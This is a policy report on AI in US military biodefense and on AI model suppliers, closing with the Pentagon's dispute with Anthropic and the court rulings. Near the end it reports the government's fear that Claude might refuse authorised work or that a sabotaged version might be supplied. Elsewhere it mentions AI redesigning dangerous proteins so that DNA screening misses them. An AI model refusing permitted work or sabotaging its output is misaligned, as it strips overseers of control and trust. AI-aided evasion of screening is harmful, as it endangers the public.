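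Changing one number is easy in a model this small. Real models also track things like age, location and hospital beds, often in code that few people understand. When COVID-19 began, even good teams could take weeks to change, test and correct a model, according to DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling* (2021). Dozens of simulators appeared, but the officials who relied on them could not trace a forecast back to its assumptions.

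### DARPA's ASKEM programme

That 2021 document invited researchers to join ASKEM, a 42-month DARPA programme to build models faster and record where each part came from. The programme also covered space weather, to check that the tools would work outside epidemics. Uncharted Software, a Canadian company, received a $19.3 million contract expected to end in January 2026, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project*. Uncharted built Terarium, the workbench that connects the programme's tools.

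A Terarium user first uploads scientific papers, datasets or existing models. The software extracts the equations, the values of parameters such as *β*, and any public health measures. The user can then change the model without writing much code, for example by adding a category for people in hospital or splitting the population by age. The software adjusts the model to fit past case numbers and checks it for impossible predictions. Finally, it simulates different policies and ranks the results, according to DARPA ASKEM's *Integrated HMI System*. A commander could use this to compare closing the dining hall with delaying a deployment.

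DARPA planned to have an independent team give modellers the same problems with and without the ASKEM tools, then compare speed, accuracy, ease of updating and how well the modellers could explain the results. It wanted the tools' forecasts for one to four weeks ahead to beat the CDC's combined forecast every week. In one early trial, in January 2023, researchers had to work out how a population's mix of ages changes an epidemic. *Evaluation Scenario 1*, one team's solution, attributes the questions to DARPA and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government.

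That last target matters most, because a faster model is useful only if its forecasts are good enough to act on. The CDC's combined forecast is a fair benchmark, since averaging many models tends to cancel out some of their individual errors. ASKEM should help most when new research keeps changing what modellers know about a disease, but it cannot help much when nobody has yet measured how long people stay infectious. About three years into the programme, DARPA's *Advanced Disease Outbreaks Simulation Capabilities* (2025) asked for new ideas because gaps in outbreak modelling remained.

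Language models are also weak at extracting information from research papers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) tested them on epidemic papers. They scored between 72 and 85 for naming the software a study used, between 32 and 49 for sorting papers into detailed subfields, and between 54 and 71 for identifying whether the researchers had evaluated their disease model. A modeller who relied on the AI alone might therefore build on a disease model that nobody had evaluated.

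Newer systems automate more of the work. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that takes a written request, looks up the disease, chooses a type of model and runs the simulations. The agents are instructed to record why they chose each model and number, so that a reviewer can challenge them. This is a sensible safeguard, although an agent can write a convincing reason for a bad choice.

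Forecasts also need explanations that commanders can use. If a base doubles its testing, recorded cases may double even though nobody else has fallen ill. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* recommends that models give a short reason, such as a shift in testing or travel, whenever a forecast changes, and that they support expert judgment rather than replace it. The commander in the barracks example would need to know that the required cut lies between 54% and 70%, because a single figure would hide the main uncertainty.

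### Designing drugs and antibodies

Antibodies are proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it infecting cells. Drug makers can mass-produce a single antibody, called a monoclonal antibody, to give to patients. But a virus changes as it spreads, and an antibody that attached well last year may no longer do so. Developers then have to find a new antibody or alter the old one, and there are too many possible versions to test them all.

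The Pentagon's GUIDE programme (Generative Unconstrained Intelligent Drug Engineering) uses AI to narrow the search for drugs. *The Known Unknowns* (Burkhalter, 2024) describes how its software learns from about 50 years of molecular studies, using Department of Energy supercomputers. The software proposes around 300 candidates, which scientists test in a laboratory. They look for a drug that is safe, works against the disease, behaves well in the body and is practical to manufacture. The results, including those from failed candidates, go back into the software to improve the next round.

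GUIDE's main reported success was restoring COVID-19 antibodies that had lost their effect as the virus evolved. This is useful because armed forces would rather update an existing drug than start again with each variant. However, Burkhalter, a contractor who supports the Pentagon's communications, does not report how strong the restored antibodies were or what kind of tests they passed. A restored antibody is also a new molecule, so it still has to go through trials.

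A good result on COVID-19 is weak evidence of how GUIDE would do against a rare disease, because few viruses have attracted so much research. Militaries also worry about diseases that infect a few dozen people a year in remote places, for which scientists may have studied only a handful of antibodies. Most biological design tools need complete, high-quality data to learn from, according to the National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025). AlphaFold, the best-known AI tool for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very accurate for proteins that scientists already know well.

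The practical way to protect forces is to run more experiments on rare diseases before an outbreak. Automated laboratories can test many candidates at once, and some AI models can pick the experiments that would most reduce the uncertainty in their predictions. However, the National Academies do not expect AI to replace experiments in the near term.

### Why faster discovery saves less time than it seems

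Military countermeasures have historically taken more than five years to develop and field, by which time the threat may have changed. The causes include technical problems, regulatory requirements, handovers between separate development offices and dependence on industry, according to a February 2026 article from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

Suppose a countermeasure takes five years to develop, including one year for discovery. If AI cuts discovery to a month, the whole process still takes four years and one month. Even instant discovery would save only one year, while halving the other four years would save two.

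AI could save more time by choosing better candidates than by finding them sooner. Suppose developers try one candidate at a time, half of all candidates fail in later testing, and each failure adds two years. Failures then add an average of two years before a candidate succeeds. If AI raises the success rate from a half to two-thirds, that average falls to one year. The year saved is slightly more than the 11 months saved by faster discovery, and the two savings can be added together. GUIDE's attention to safety and manufacturing at the design stage therefore makes sense, but only years of trials will show whether its candidates fail less often.

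AI can do little to shorten clinical trials. It can help design them, recruit volunteers and analyse the data, but researchers still have to wait to see what a drug does in the body. They also need enough volunteers to notice rare side effects. If 300 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a force of 100,000, that rate would mean 1,000 serious reactions. With 3,000 volunteers and no serious reactions, that upper limit falls to about 100.

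Showing that a countermeasure works is especially hard when the disease is rare and deadly. Too few people catch it naturally for an ordinary trial, and researchers cannot ethically infect volunteers. In such cases the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can accept evidence of effectiveness from animals, together with safety tests in people. But animals do not always respond as humans do, and an AI model trained on animal data will have the same limitation.

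Doing much of this work before an outbreak is probably the best way to save time. Burkhalter compares a monoclonal antibody to a truck chassis that can carry different loads, because developers can reuse the same basic structure and production methods. If the Pentagon takes several antibodies through early safety trials in peacetime, it will have a head start when a related disease appears. The FDA's expanded access rules sometimes let doctors give patients an unapproved drug, which helps a small number of very sick people sooner but does not provide enough doses for an army.

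### Manufacturing enough doses

AI can study records from past production runs and look for settings that produce more of a drug or spoil fewer batches. The National Academies see promise in this, partly because manufacturers have data that has not yet been used to train AI. DARPA wants to go further and has asked researchers to propose systems that produce treatments quickly and automatically, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon seeks AI-driven bio solutions to protect troops*. A request for research proposals does not show that such systems work.

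Even if AI substantially increased a factory's output, troops would still wait a long time for doses. If 100,000 troops need two doses each and a factory makes 5,000 doses a week, supplying them all will take 40 weeks. If AI raises output by 20%, it will take just over 33 weeks. A second factory of the same size would cut the wait to 20 weeks, but only if the Pentagon had paid for it before the outbreak. Diagnostic tests are much easier to make than drugs, which is one reason field production has started with them.

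### Working out where an outbreak came from

AI can help with attribution (working out who or what was responsible) by comparing a pathogen's genetic sequence with thousands of others and looking for features that rarely occur in nature or that resemble a particular laboratory's work. DARPA is also interested in isotopic signatures, small differences in a material's atoms that can give clues about where it was made. Both approaches are still being researched.

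Suppose one outbreak in 1,000 involves an engineered pathogen, and a tool detects 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the natural ones. When the tool flags an outbreak, the chance that the pathogen is engineered is only about 9%, so investigators would need other evidence, such as intelligence reports, interviews and samples from the place where the first people fell ill.

Even proof that a pathogen was engineered would not identify an attacker, because the pathogen might have escaped by accident from a legitimate laboratory. A database can match a pathogen only to laboratories whose work it contains, and a secret weapons programme is unlikely to share its sequences. AI can help investigators decide where to look, but retaliating on the basis of its output alone would be dangerous.

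Better attribution may discourage a biological attack, because a government that expects to be caught has more to lose. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence for this reason. Its value depends on whether other countries believe the result, so investigators would need to show evidence that foreign scientists can check.

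### What the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommends

In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy panel at the Atlantic Council think tank, added AI to its technology priorities for biodefense and set out six areas for investment. The judgments in the right-hand column are based on what armed forces already have: troops to monitor, secure laboratories, intelligence, and money for products with no commercial market.

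| Task the Commission named | How well placed is a military to do it? |
|---|---|
| Surveillance, forecasting and detection of unusual patterns in people, animals, plants and the environment | Well placed for its own troops and bases, but dependent on civilian agencies for most other data |
| Diagnostics, countermeasure discovery, reviews of research and response planning | Well placed for field tests and rare threats, but dependent on companies to make drugs and on the FDA to approve them |
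| Forensics and attribution, including telling natural sequences from AI-designed ones | Partly placed, because it has intelligence and laboratories but needs outside scientists to make its findings credible |
| Watermarks and other ways to trace sequences that AI tools design | Poorly placed, because the makers of the tools have to build these in |
| Secure testing of AI models for dangerous biological abilities | Partly placed, because it can supply secret threat information and secure facilities but needs developers to provide the models |
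| Screening and monitoring of DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and similar services | Poorly placed, because most of these businesses and their customers are civilian |

The Commission has good reason to include screening. Researchers showed in 2025 that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed the genetic sequences that encode them. A military can require its contractors to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but it cannot impose that rule on everyone else. Watermarks have a similar weakness because an attacker can choose a design tool that does not add them.

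The Commission also wants datasets, test facilities and trained staff in place before a crisis. A military may be able to contribute most to this preparation. A drug company has little reason to spend years studying a disease that infects a few dozen people a year, but an army may have to send troops where the disease occurs.

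## How has the US military organised biodefense?

The Chemical and Biological Defense Program, whose present legal basis Congress established in 1993, is the centre of US military biodefense. It is a dedicated biodefense programme because it has its own mandate, budget, staff and oversight, but it is not dedicated to AI. The military's AI tools for spotting outbreaks, identifying pathogens and designing drugs are separate projects, and none of the programme's budget lines has AI in its name.

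### One office and one account

The US military made biological weapons until President Nixon ended that work in 1969. The Pentagon then gave up its leading role in national biodefense but kept the duty of protecting its own people. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) thinks it was right to give up the lead. *Archive Copy*, the text of a strategy that Burr, Grotte and colleagues (2021) drafted for the Army, says that the Army's knowledge of biodefense had waned since 1969 and that only parts of the medical and chemical-defence branches still prepared for an attack.

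The 1993 law, now part of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, centralised the remaining work. It requires the defence secretary to make a single office responsible for coordinating chemical and biological defence, including its medical side. The Army is the "executive agent", meaning it coordinates what all the services need and reviews the funding. Most funding requests go into a separate account, which makes it harder for the Army, Navy and Air Force to buy incompatible equipment, such as masks.

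Congress loosened that last rule in 2023, and the services may now also request money for the programme in their own budgets. This could increase funding but makes the total harder to add up.

### From the laboratory to the soldier

Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, chemical and biological defence, is responsible for the programme. His deputy Ian Watson sets its guidance, manages its budget and oversees its research and purchases, according to the Department of War's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense*.

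Suppose intelligence officers suspect that an enemy has made a toxin for which troops have no portable test. The Army combines the services' requirements so that one test will work both on a ship and in the field. The Joint Science and Technology Office then pays scientists to find a way to detect the toxin. This office is part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which works against weapons of mass destruction. To work with the real toxin, the scientists may need the secure laboratories at USAMRIID, the Army's infectious-disease institute.

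Once a prototype works, an acquisition office called the Capability Program Executive for Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Defense (CPE CBRND) takes over and supplies the finished test to all the services. If a company already sells something suitable, the office can buy it and skip most of the development. It does this for chemical and radiation detectors, decontamination equipment and tools that help troops follow what is happening around them. Biological detectors are not on that list, perhaps because field samples are hard to analyse reliably.

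DARPA works alongside this process on riskier ideas. Since 1996 the law has let it run its own research on chemical and biological defence, provided it tries to avoid unnecessary duplication.

The Global Emerging Infections Surveillance programme, part of the Defense Health Agency, tracks which diseases troops are likely to encounter. During African Lion, an exercise in April and May 2026, it coordinated experts from Army and Navy laboratories, who assessed the risks beforehand and analysed samples for commanders. Colonel Dennison Segui, who commands one of the laboratories, told DVIDS that such work frees commanders from taking precautions against threats that are not present. Needless precautions slow an army down, but the account gives no figures for how much time the laboratories saved.

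The process for getting equipment from the laboratory to soldiers suits masks better than AI. A mask stays much the same for years after the acquisition office issues it, but software that identifies pathogens needs new genetic sequences as viruses evolve. After delivery, someone has to be responsible for the software, pay for updates and check that each update has not made it worse. If neither the research office nor the acquisition office takes on that job, a good tool could become unreliable within a year or two.

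### Where the money goes

The table gives the programme's funding in millions of dollars. It combines research figures from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) with purchasing figures from its *Exhibit P-1* (2026). The figures cover chemical as well as biological defence.

| Stage | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and applied research | 261 | 232 | 235 |
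| Advanced technology | 230 | 241 | 310 |
| Prototypes | 284 | 267 | 391 |
| Final development | 251 | 232 | 262 |
| Improvements to equipment in use | 73 | 77 | 83 |
| Management | 101 | 69 | 89 |
| Purchases | 388 | 411 | 341 |
| **Total** | **1,588** | **1,529** | **1,711** |

The fiscal 2027 request is 12% higher than the fiscal 2026 budget. Spending on prototypes would rise by 46%, while spending on purchases would fall by 17%. This shift makes sense if the prototypes are good and the Pentagon buys them in a few years, but troops would probably get less new equipment in the meantime.

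The administration requested about $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service, so even the larger sum for chemical and biological defence would be roughly 0.12% of the total. If Congress passes a full-year stopgap at the old level instead, the programme will get about $180 million less than the administration requested.

Other biodefense money is outside this account. DTRA has requested another $682 million for its own research against weapons of mass destruction, which includes nuclear threats. DARPA's share has become hard to trace. In fiscal 2025, three of its budget lines had "medical", "biomedical" or "biological" in their names and together received $519 million, some of it for materials research. All three have received nothing since. This looks like relabelling rather than a cut, because DARPA's lines for electronics and tactical technology also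 lost their funding at the same time, while its total budget grew. But the new lines have names such as "Warfighting Performance", which do not show how much goes to biology.

### Two Army strategies with the same diagnosis

The Army decided it needed a biodefense strategy when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted its recruitment, training and exercises. In summer 2020 it asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, to write one, and a deputy chief of staff signed the strategy in March 2021. Burr and colleagues divided the work into four parts: knowledge, awareness of biological threats, readiness and modernisation.

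The central problem in military biodefense is that protecting soldiers can stop them from fighting. Protective suits slow people down, and a quarantine can halt a whole unit. Commanders who know little about a new disease may restrict movement more than necessary, and an enemy can encourage this by spreading false reports. Vaccines and preventive drugs would remove much of the conflict between safety and movement, but Burr and colleagues did not expect the Army ever to have them for every threat.

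The Army published a new biodefense strategy in October 2026. According to Defense One, the Army aims to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035 through new training, earlier warning and tougher equipment. Vincent reported that Alison Tamasi, of the Army's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, called the strategy "a big pivot" from the 2021 version because it makes biodefense a task for the whole Army rather than a local medical or chemical speciality.

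The shift is smaller than that description suggests. In its 2021 strategy, the Army already called for a "whole-of-Army" approach, complained that biodefense had been left to specialists, and wanted troops to be able to move freely despite a biological threat. Both strategies also state that COVID-19 exposed shortfalls in the Army's capabilities. The Army most likely repeated these points within five years because it had not finished fixing the problems it identified in 2021.

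The 2021 strategy grew out of a pandemic and gave natural disease as much attention as biological attack. The foreword to the 2026 strategy, by the former Army secretary Dan Driscoll, instead emphasises enemies who could use AI and biotechnology to engineer weapons that cripple supply lines and mobilisation. Officials also now expect AI to help commanders understand threats and to counter enemy attempts to spread panic.

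The strategy's first two years should show whether this attempt is more serious, because by then the Army will have had to write budgets and training plans with the strategy to work from. A published measure of biological readiness would be an early sign that it is. Burr and colleagues told the Army in 2021 to define such readiness and set measures for it, and without them nobody can tell how close the Army is to its 2035 goal.

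### What it means to fight through an attack

Officials describe the new aim as learning to "fight through" biological threats, which means accepting some risk and slower work instead of stopping.

Suppose a sensor at a military port detects a possible biological agent. The port normally unloads 1,000 tonnes of supplies a day. If the commander closes it for a week to wait for laboratory results, the army loses 7,000 tonnes. If crews keep working in protective suits at 60% of their normal speed, it loses 2,800 tonnes that week. But if experts report after one day that only one of the ten berths is contaminated, the commander can close that berth and crews can work without suits at the other nine. The army then loses 400 tonnes on the first day and 100 tonnes on each of the next six, or 1,000 in total.

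These figures are invented, but they illustrate how quick, reliable advice can be worth more than tougher equipment. But if the experts wrongly clear a contaminated berth, the crews who took off their suits will fall ill, and the port may have to close anyway.

### Deterrence and the missing posture

The Pentagon as a whole has moved more slowly than the Army. GAO found that it lacked a comprehensive biodefense strategy showing, for example, where it needed resources. GAO recommended to the defence secretary that the Pentagon write one, assess its capabilities and gaps, and give guidance on how to include biological threats in joint exercises.

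The Pentagon published its first department-wide biodefense assessment, the *2023 Biodefense Posture Review*, in the same period. Deborah Rosenblum, the assistant secretary then responsible, said it assessed biological threats through 2035 and outlined significant reforms, according to HDIAC, a Pentagon information centre. An annex covers the lessons of COVID-19.

In March 2026 DTRA and the National Defense University presented a framework for deterring biological attacks. Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, describes its basis as four Cs:

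- **Capability:** getting detection tools and medical countermeasures to troops quickly, starting in the Indo-Pacific.
- **Credibility:** being able to identify an attacker and being willing to respond.
- **Communication:** telling adversaries that an attack would fail and bring a response.
- **Commitment:** upholding the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, and preparing allies.

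The Pentagon's practical work would fall into three areas: preparing for an attack by training its forces and using the Biosurveillance Information Platform, limiting adversaries' access to expertise and sensitive data, and using AI to help identify whoever was responsible for an attack.

The framework aims to deter enemies by making an attack useless, because troops detect it early and carry on, and by threatening punishment, which works only if the United States can prove who was responsible. Attribution is still too unreliable to depend on heavily, and AI has not solved the problem. A force that can keep fighting is therefore probably the better deterrent, since it reduces the enemy's gain whether or not anyone identifies the attacker.

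Tune reported in March that an update to the Posture Review was coming. On 12 October Army officials told reporters that a department-wide "biodeterrent posture", which may be the same document, was "imminent". The Army therefore published its plan before the department's. Tamasi said the Army had not worked in isolation, and Lieutenant Colonel Kingery, who led the strategy's development, stressed that the services' data systems must work together. If the department later sets different data standards, the Army may still have to rebuild some of its systems.

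### What the Arctic Edge drill showed

The best-known measured result comes from a drill in February 2026, alongside Exercise Arctic Edge in Alaska and Greenland. A DTRA support team urgently asked USAMRIID what to wear, how to treat people and how to decontaminate the area after a possible exposure to saxitoxin, a paralysing poison that can build up in shellfish. DVIDS reported that USAMRIID's scientists answered in less than 24 hours.

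They were quick because the Joint Science and Technology Office pays for a preselected panel of experts at the institute. The account does not mention AI, but it is relevant to AI projects because much of the delay came from organisation. If the team had not known whom to ask, a faster model would not have helped.

It is unclear how much time the panel saved. A DVIDS article puts the usual wait at "months", while a DTRA official quoted in it compares hours with weeks. Neither gives an example of an earlier request. In a real emergency, an answer within a day would be early enough to protect troops who have not yet entered the area, but too late for some of those already exposed, since saxitoxin can stop a person's breathing within hours.

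A drill like this can show that the right people can reach each other and have permission to give advice. It is a much poorer guide to how the system would perform in a war. The team asked about a named toxin, so nobody had to identify an unknown one, and a toxin does not spread from person to person. Colonel Dennis Ruffolo, an Army health official, told Defense One that the challenge will be collecting and analysing samples during a crisis or conflict. A single success is also weak evidence, because a system that meets its deadline only half the time has an even chance of passing any one drill.

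A more demanding test would come without warning and start with an unlabelled sample. Several units would ask for help at once, and at least one would have a broken satellite link. The organisers should also publish how long each step took. In a March 2023 report on biodefense across the federal government, GAO found that agencies had no shared process for setting exercise priorities or monitoring results. Without one, the same problem can recur across drills without anybody noticing the pattern.

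### New biotechnology laws

According to *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* (Giordano, 2025), the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 contains 17 new provisions on biotechnology. They set up a Biotechnology Management Office under the deputy defence secretary and require a strategy that covers manufacturing, supply chains, wargames and training. They also authorise research on biomanufacturing (using living cells to make products) and restrict purchases from biotechnology companies with ties to adversaries.

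Biotechnology is much wider than biodefense; the Army alone has requested $37 million in fiscal 2027 for biotechnology research on materials. The new office could still help biodefense a great deal if it expands the capacity to make vaccines and antibodies. But it could also compete with biodefense programmes for scientists, and commanders may be more interested in new materials than in a drug they hope never to need.

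The Pentagon plans to end two of its three biomanufacturing initiatives after fiscal 2027 and 2028, and other efforts are many years from operating, according to a February 2026 GAO report. Officials expected to finish a roadmap for future biotechnology investment by September 2026. Unless the Pentagon replaces the two initiatives, it will have a new office to promote biotechnology but less support for manufacturing.

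### No single AI programme

The published budget does not show how much the Pentagon spends on AI for biodefense. The programme's research budget is divided by stage of development, so GUIDE, the AI drug-design project, could be in the same budget line as work on masks. Cyber Command, by contrast, has a separate budget line for AI.

The lack of a budget label for AI does not prove that little is being spent on it. The Army's three research budget lines named for AI received $68 million in fiscal 2026 and have no request for fiscal 2027, although the Army is clearly using more AI. The work has presumably moved elsewhere in the budget. Still, Congress cannot judge whether AI in biodefense is worth the money without knowing how much it costs.

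Much more money could in principle come from outside the programme. The administration has requested $29.5 billion for the "AI Arsenal", a set of secure data centres and the chips to fill them, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). That is 17 times the whole request for chemical and biological defence. Biodefense researchers, like cyber defenders, could benefit from even a small share of those computers. However, the administration wants Congress to provide the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass certain budget bills. Approval looks doubtful once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

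The record therefore shows several AI projects for biodefense but no dedicated AI programme. Keeping the projects separate is at least partly justified. Putting them under one manager would save little work, because a tool that looks for unusual patterns in clinic records has little in common with one that designs antibodies. The people who run each project also need to be close to the doctors or chemists who will use the results.

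All the projects need computing power, data in compatible formats and independent tests of whether the AI works better than the older method, and meeting these needs separately is wasteful. Burr and colleagues warned in 2021 that the Pentagon's laws, regulations and division of roles made it hard to unite biodefense efforts. Adding a separate AI office could make that worse. Watson's office, which already oversees the programme's money, could set common standards for testing and data instead.

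The law already requires the defence secretary to report to Congress every year on chemical and biological defence, including the state of research and the equipment that troops have. The secretary could add a list of AI projects, with the cost of each, who will maintain it after delivery and how it performed compared with the method it replaces.

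## Who supplies the AI models, and on what terms?

A handful of companies make the strongest general-purpose AI models. Training one takes huge numbers of chips and scarce specialists, and companies can pay those specialists more than the government can. A programme that hunts for intruders or designs antibodies therefore has to get such a model from one of these companies, usually with conditions attached.

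For a time the Pentagon depended on a single AI supplier, Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He reasoned that the leading company can change from month to month, so a force tied to one supplier may end up with a model that has fallen behind. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 replacing Anthropic after a dispute over how the military may use the company's models. It has since signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

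### Four ways to get a model

The joint task force of Cyber Command and the NSA is working on one option, a copy of a commercial model that runs inside a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this worked with Anthropic's model, Claude. Once the copy was in place, Anthropic could not see the department's questions, alter the model or shut it down. The department still depended on Anthropic for better versions. Each new version was a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before anyone used it.

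A company can also adapt a model for defence. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security users, in March 2025. The ordinary version of Claude has a safeguard that can intervene when it detects harmful activity, while the safeguard in Claude Gov only records a risk score that Anthropic cannot see.

Adapting the model does not fix the software around it. One official told Vincent they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, or connect it to an email inbox. The estimate comes from one anonymous person, and the platform's staff were already teaching sailors to build agents in July. Still, a strong model is worth less to a network defender who can only type questions into a chat window.

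Open-weight models avoid much of the dependence on suppliers. A programme can download one, run it on its own machines, retrain it and remove its refusals, and the maker cannot take it back. But the best ones increasingly come from China, as Ondrejka (2026) notes in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. Ondrejka, whose company sells AI planning software to military commands, wants the United States to fund American alternatives.

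A Chinese model on an isolated network could not send secrets to China, but it might still write subtly faulty patches. US government lawyers arguing against Anthropic in court said AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That argument applies at least as strongly to a model from a rival power.

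The government could also build its own models. The proposed AI Arsenal would supply the computers, but the government would still need people who know how to train a leading model. A small, specialised model is much more realistic. For example, the Pentagon could train one on classified records of past intrusions, which no company has.

The table compares the four options. Its entries are general judgments, and a particular contract could change them.

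| Option | Capability | Secrecy | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on a classified network | Highest at first, but falls behind until the next version passes its tests | Good if the supplier cannot see the questions | Licences, secure computers and repeated testing | The military holds the copy, but the supplier trains the next one and may limit its use by contract |
| Model adapted for defence | Close to the commercial version, with fewer refusals | Good, for the same reason | Higher, because the supplier maintains a separate version | Better terms, but the same dependence on the supplier |
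| Open-weight model run in-house | Usually behind the leading models | Very good on an isolated network | Little or nothing for the model, but computers and skilled staff cost money | Nobody can withdraw it, but its origin may be a risk |
| Model built by the government | Probably far behind on general work, but possibly strong on narrow tasks | Very good | Highest for a general model | Greatest |

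For most defensive programmes, the best choice is probably an adapted commercial model for the hardest work and an open-weight model as a fallback.

### An early look at new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It is meant to give the government access to powerful models before they spread. Section 3 directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks.

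The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which AI companies can ask whether a model in development counts as covered. A company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

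Thirty days is a short time for defenders, because organisations take at least twice that long on average to patch a vulnerability, according to figures given at the AI Cyber Challenge. Many flaws that a new model finds would therefore still be unpatched when the 30 days ended. Defenders may get more time in practice, because the 30 days come before the release to partners, and the public release may come later still.

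The threshold also measures only cyber abilities, and section 3 has no equivalent for biology. It would not cover a specialised tool for designing proteins, however dangerous. Leading general models tend to be good at both hacking and biology, so the government may still see most of them early.

The agencies had until 1 August to set this up. Because the benchmarking is classified, outsiders can't easily tell where the threshold lies or which models have passed it. There is also little public evidence of how often companies have offered early access. Looser kinds of cooperation are more visible, such as the Gold Eagle Initiative, which has paired government and industry on cyberdefense since July. A different section of the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws. On 29 September the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with the AI industry (Robles, 2026, *White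 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The government's access to the strongest models was erratic in the weeks after the order. Federal agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos but lacked clear White House guidance on using it, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. Two weeks later, some staff at the NSA, which sets the threshold for powerful models, lost access to the newest version, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

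### The June 2026 memorandum

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes its four principles. *Adoption* means quickly putting advanced models into use through partnerships with industry. *Adaptation* means drawing on commercial and open-source technology, and developing custom systems when necessary. *Assurance* means making systems reliable, controllable and secure against interference. *Accountability* prohibits using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

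The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to review and update their purchasing processes so that they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers. It also calls for a range where agencies can test AI on national-security tasks, though Ondrejka notes that this depends on money from Congress.

The slow approval of models for classified networks shows that assurance can delay adoption. The wording on accountability prohibits surveillance only if it is unlawful, so it does not cover the uses that the Pentagon and Anthropic had already fallen out over, which might be lawful.

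### Two limits and a blacklisting

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, during talks about adding it to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's decision.

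According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University notes in *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026) that the law may let the government analyse personal data bought from companies even where it could not collect the same data itself. The limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The company also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

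The Pentagon objected mainly that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander under attack may not have time to call. Amy Zegart, also of Stanford, compares such limits to the maker of an F-35 part demanding a say in how the aircraft fights. She adds that strict rules on human control could be harmful even in defence, for example when intercepting a nuclear missile. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it becomes a supplier and reserves control over lawful uses.

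The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms from hostile countries, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two different laws. A day later, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

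### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished it for public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged new version. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties.

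The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought only its actions mattered. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

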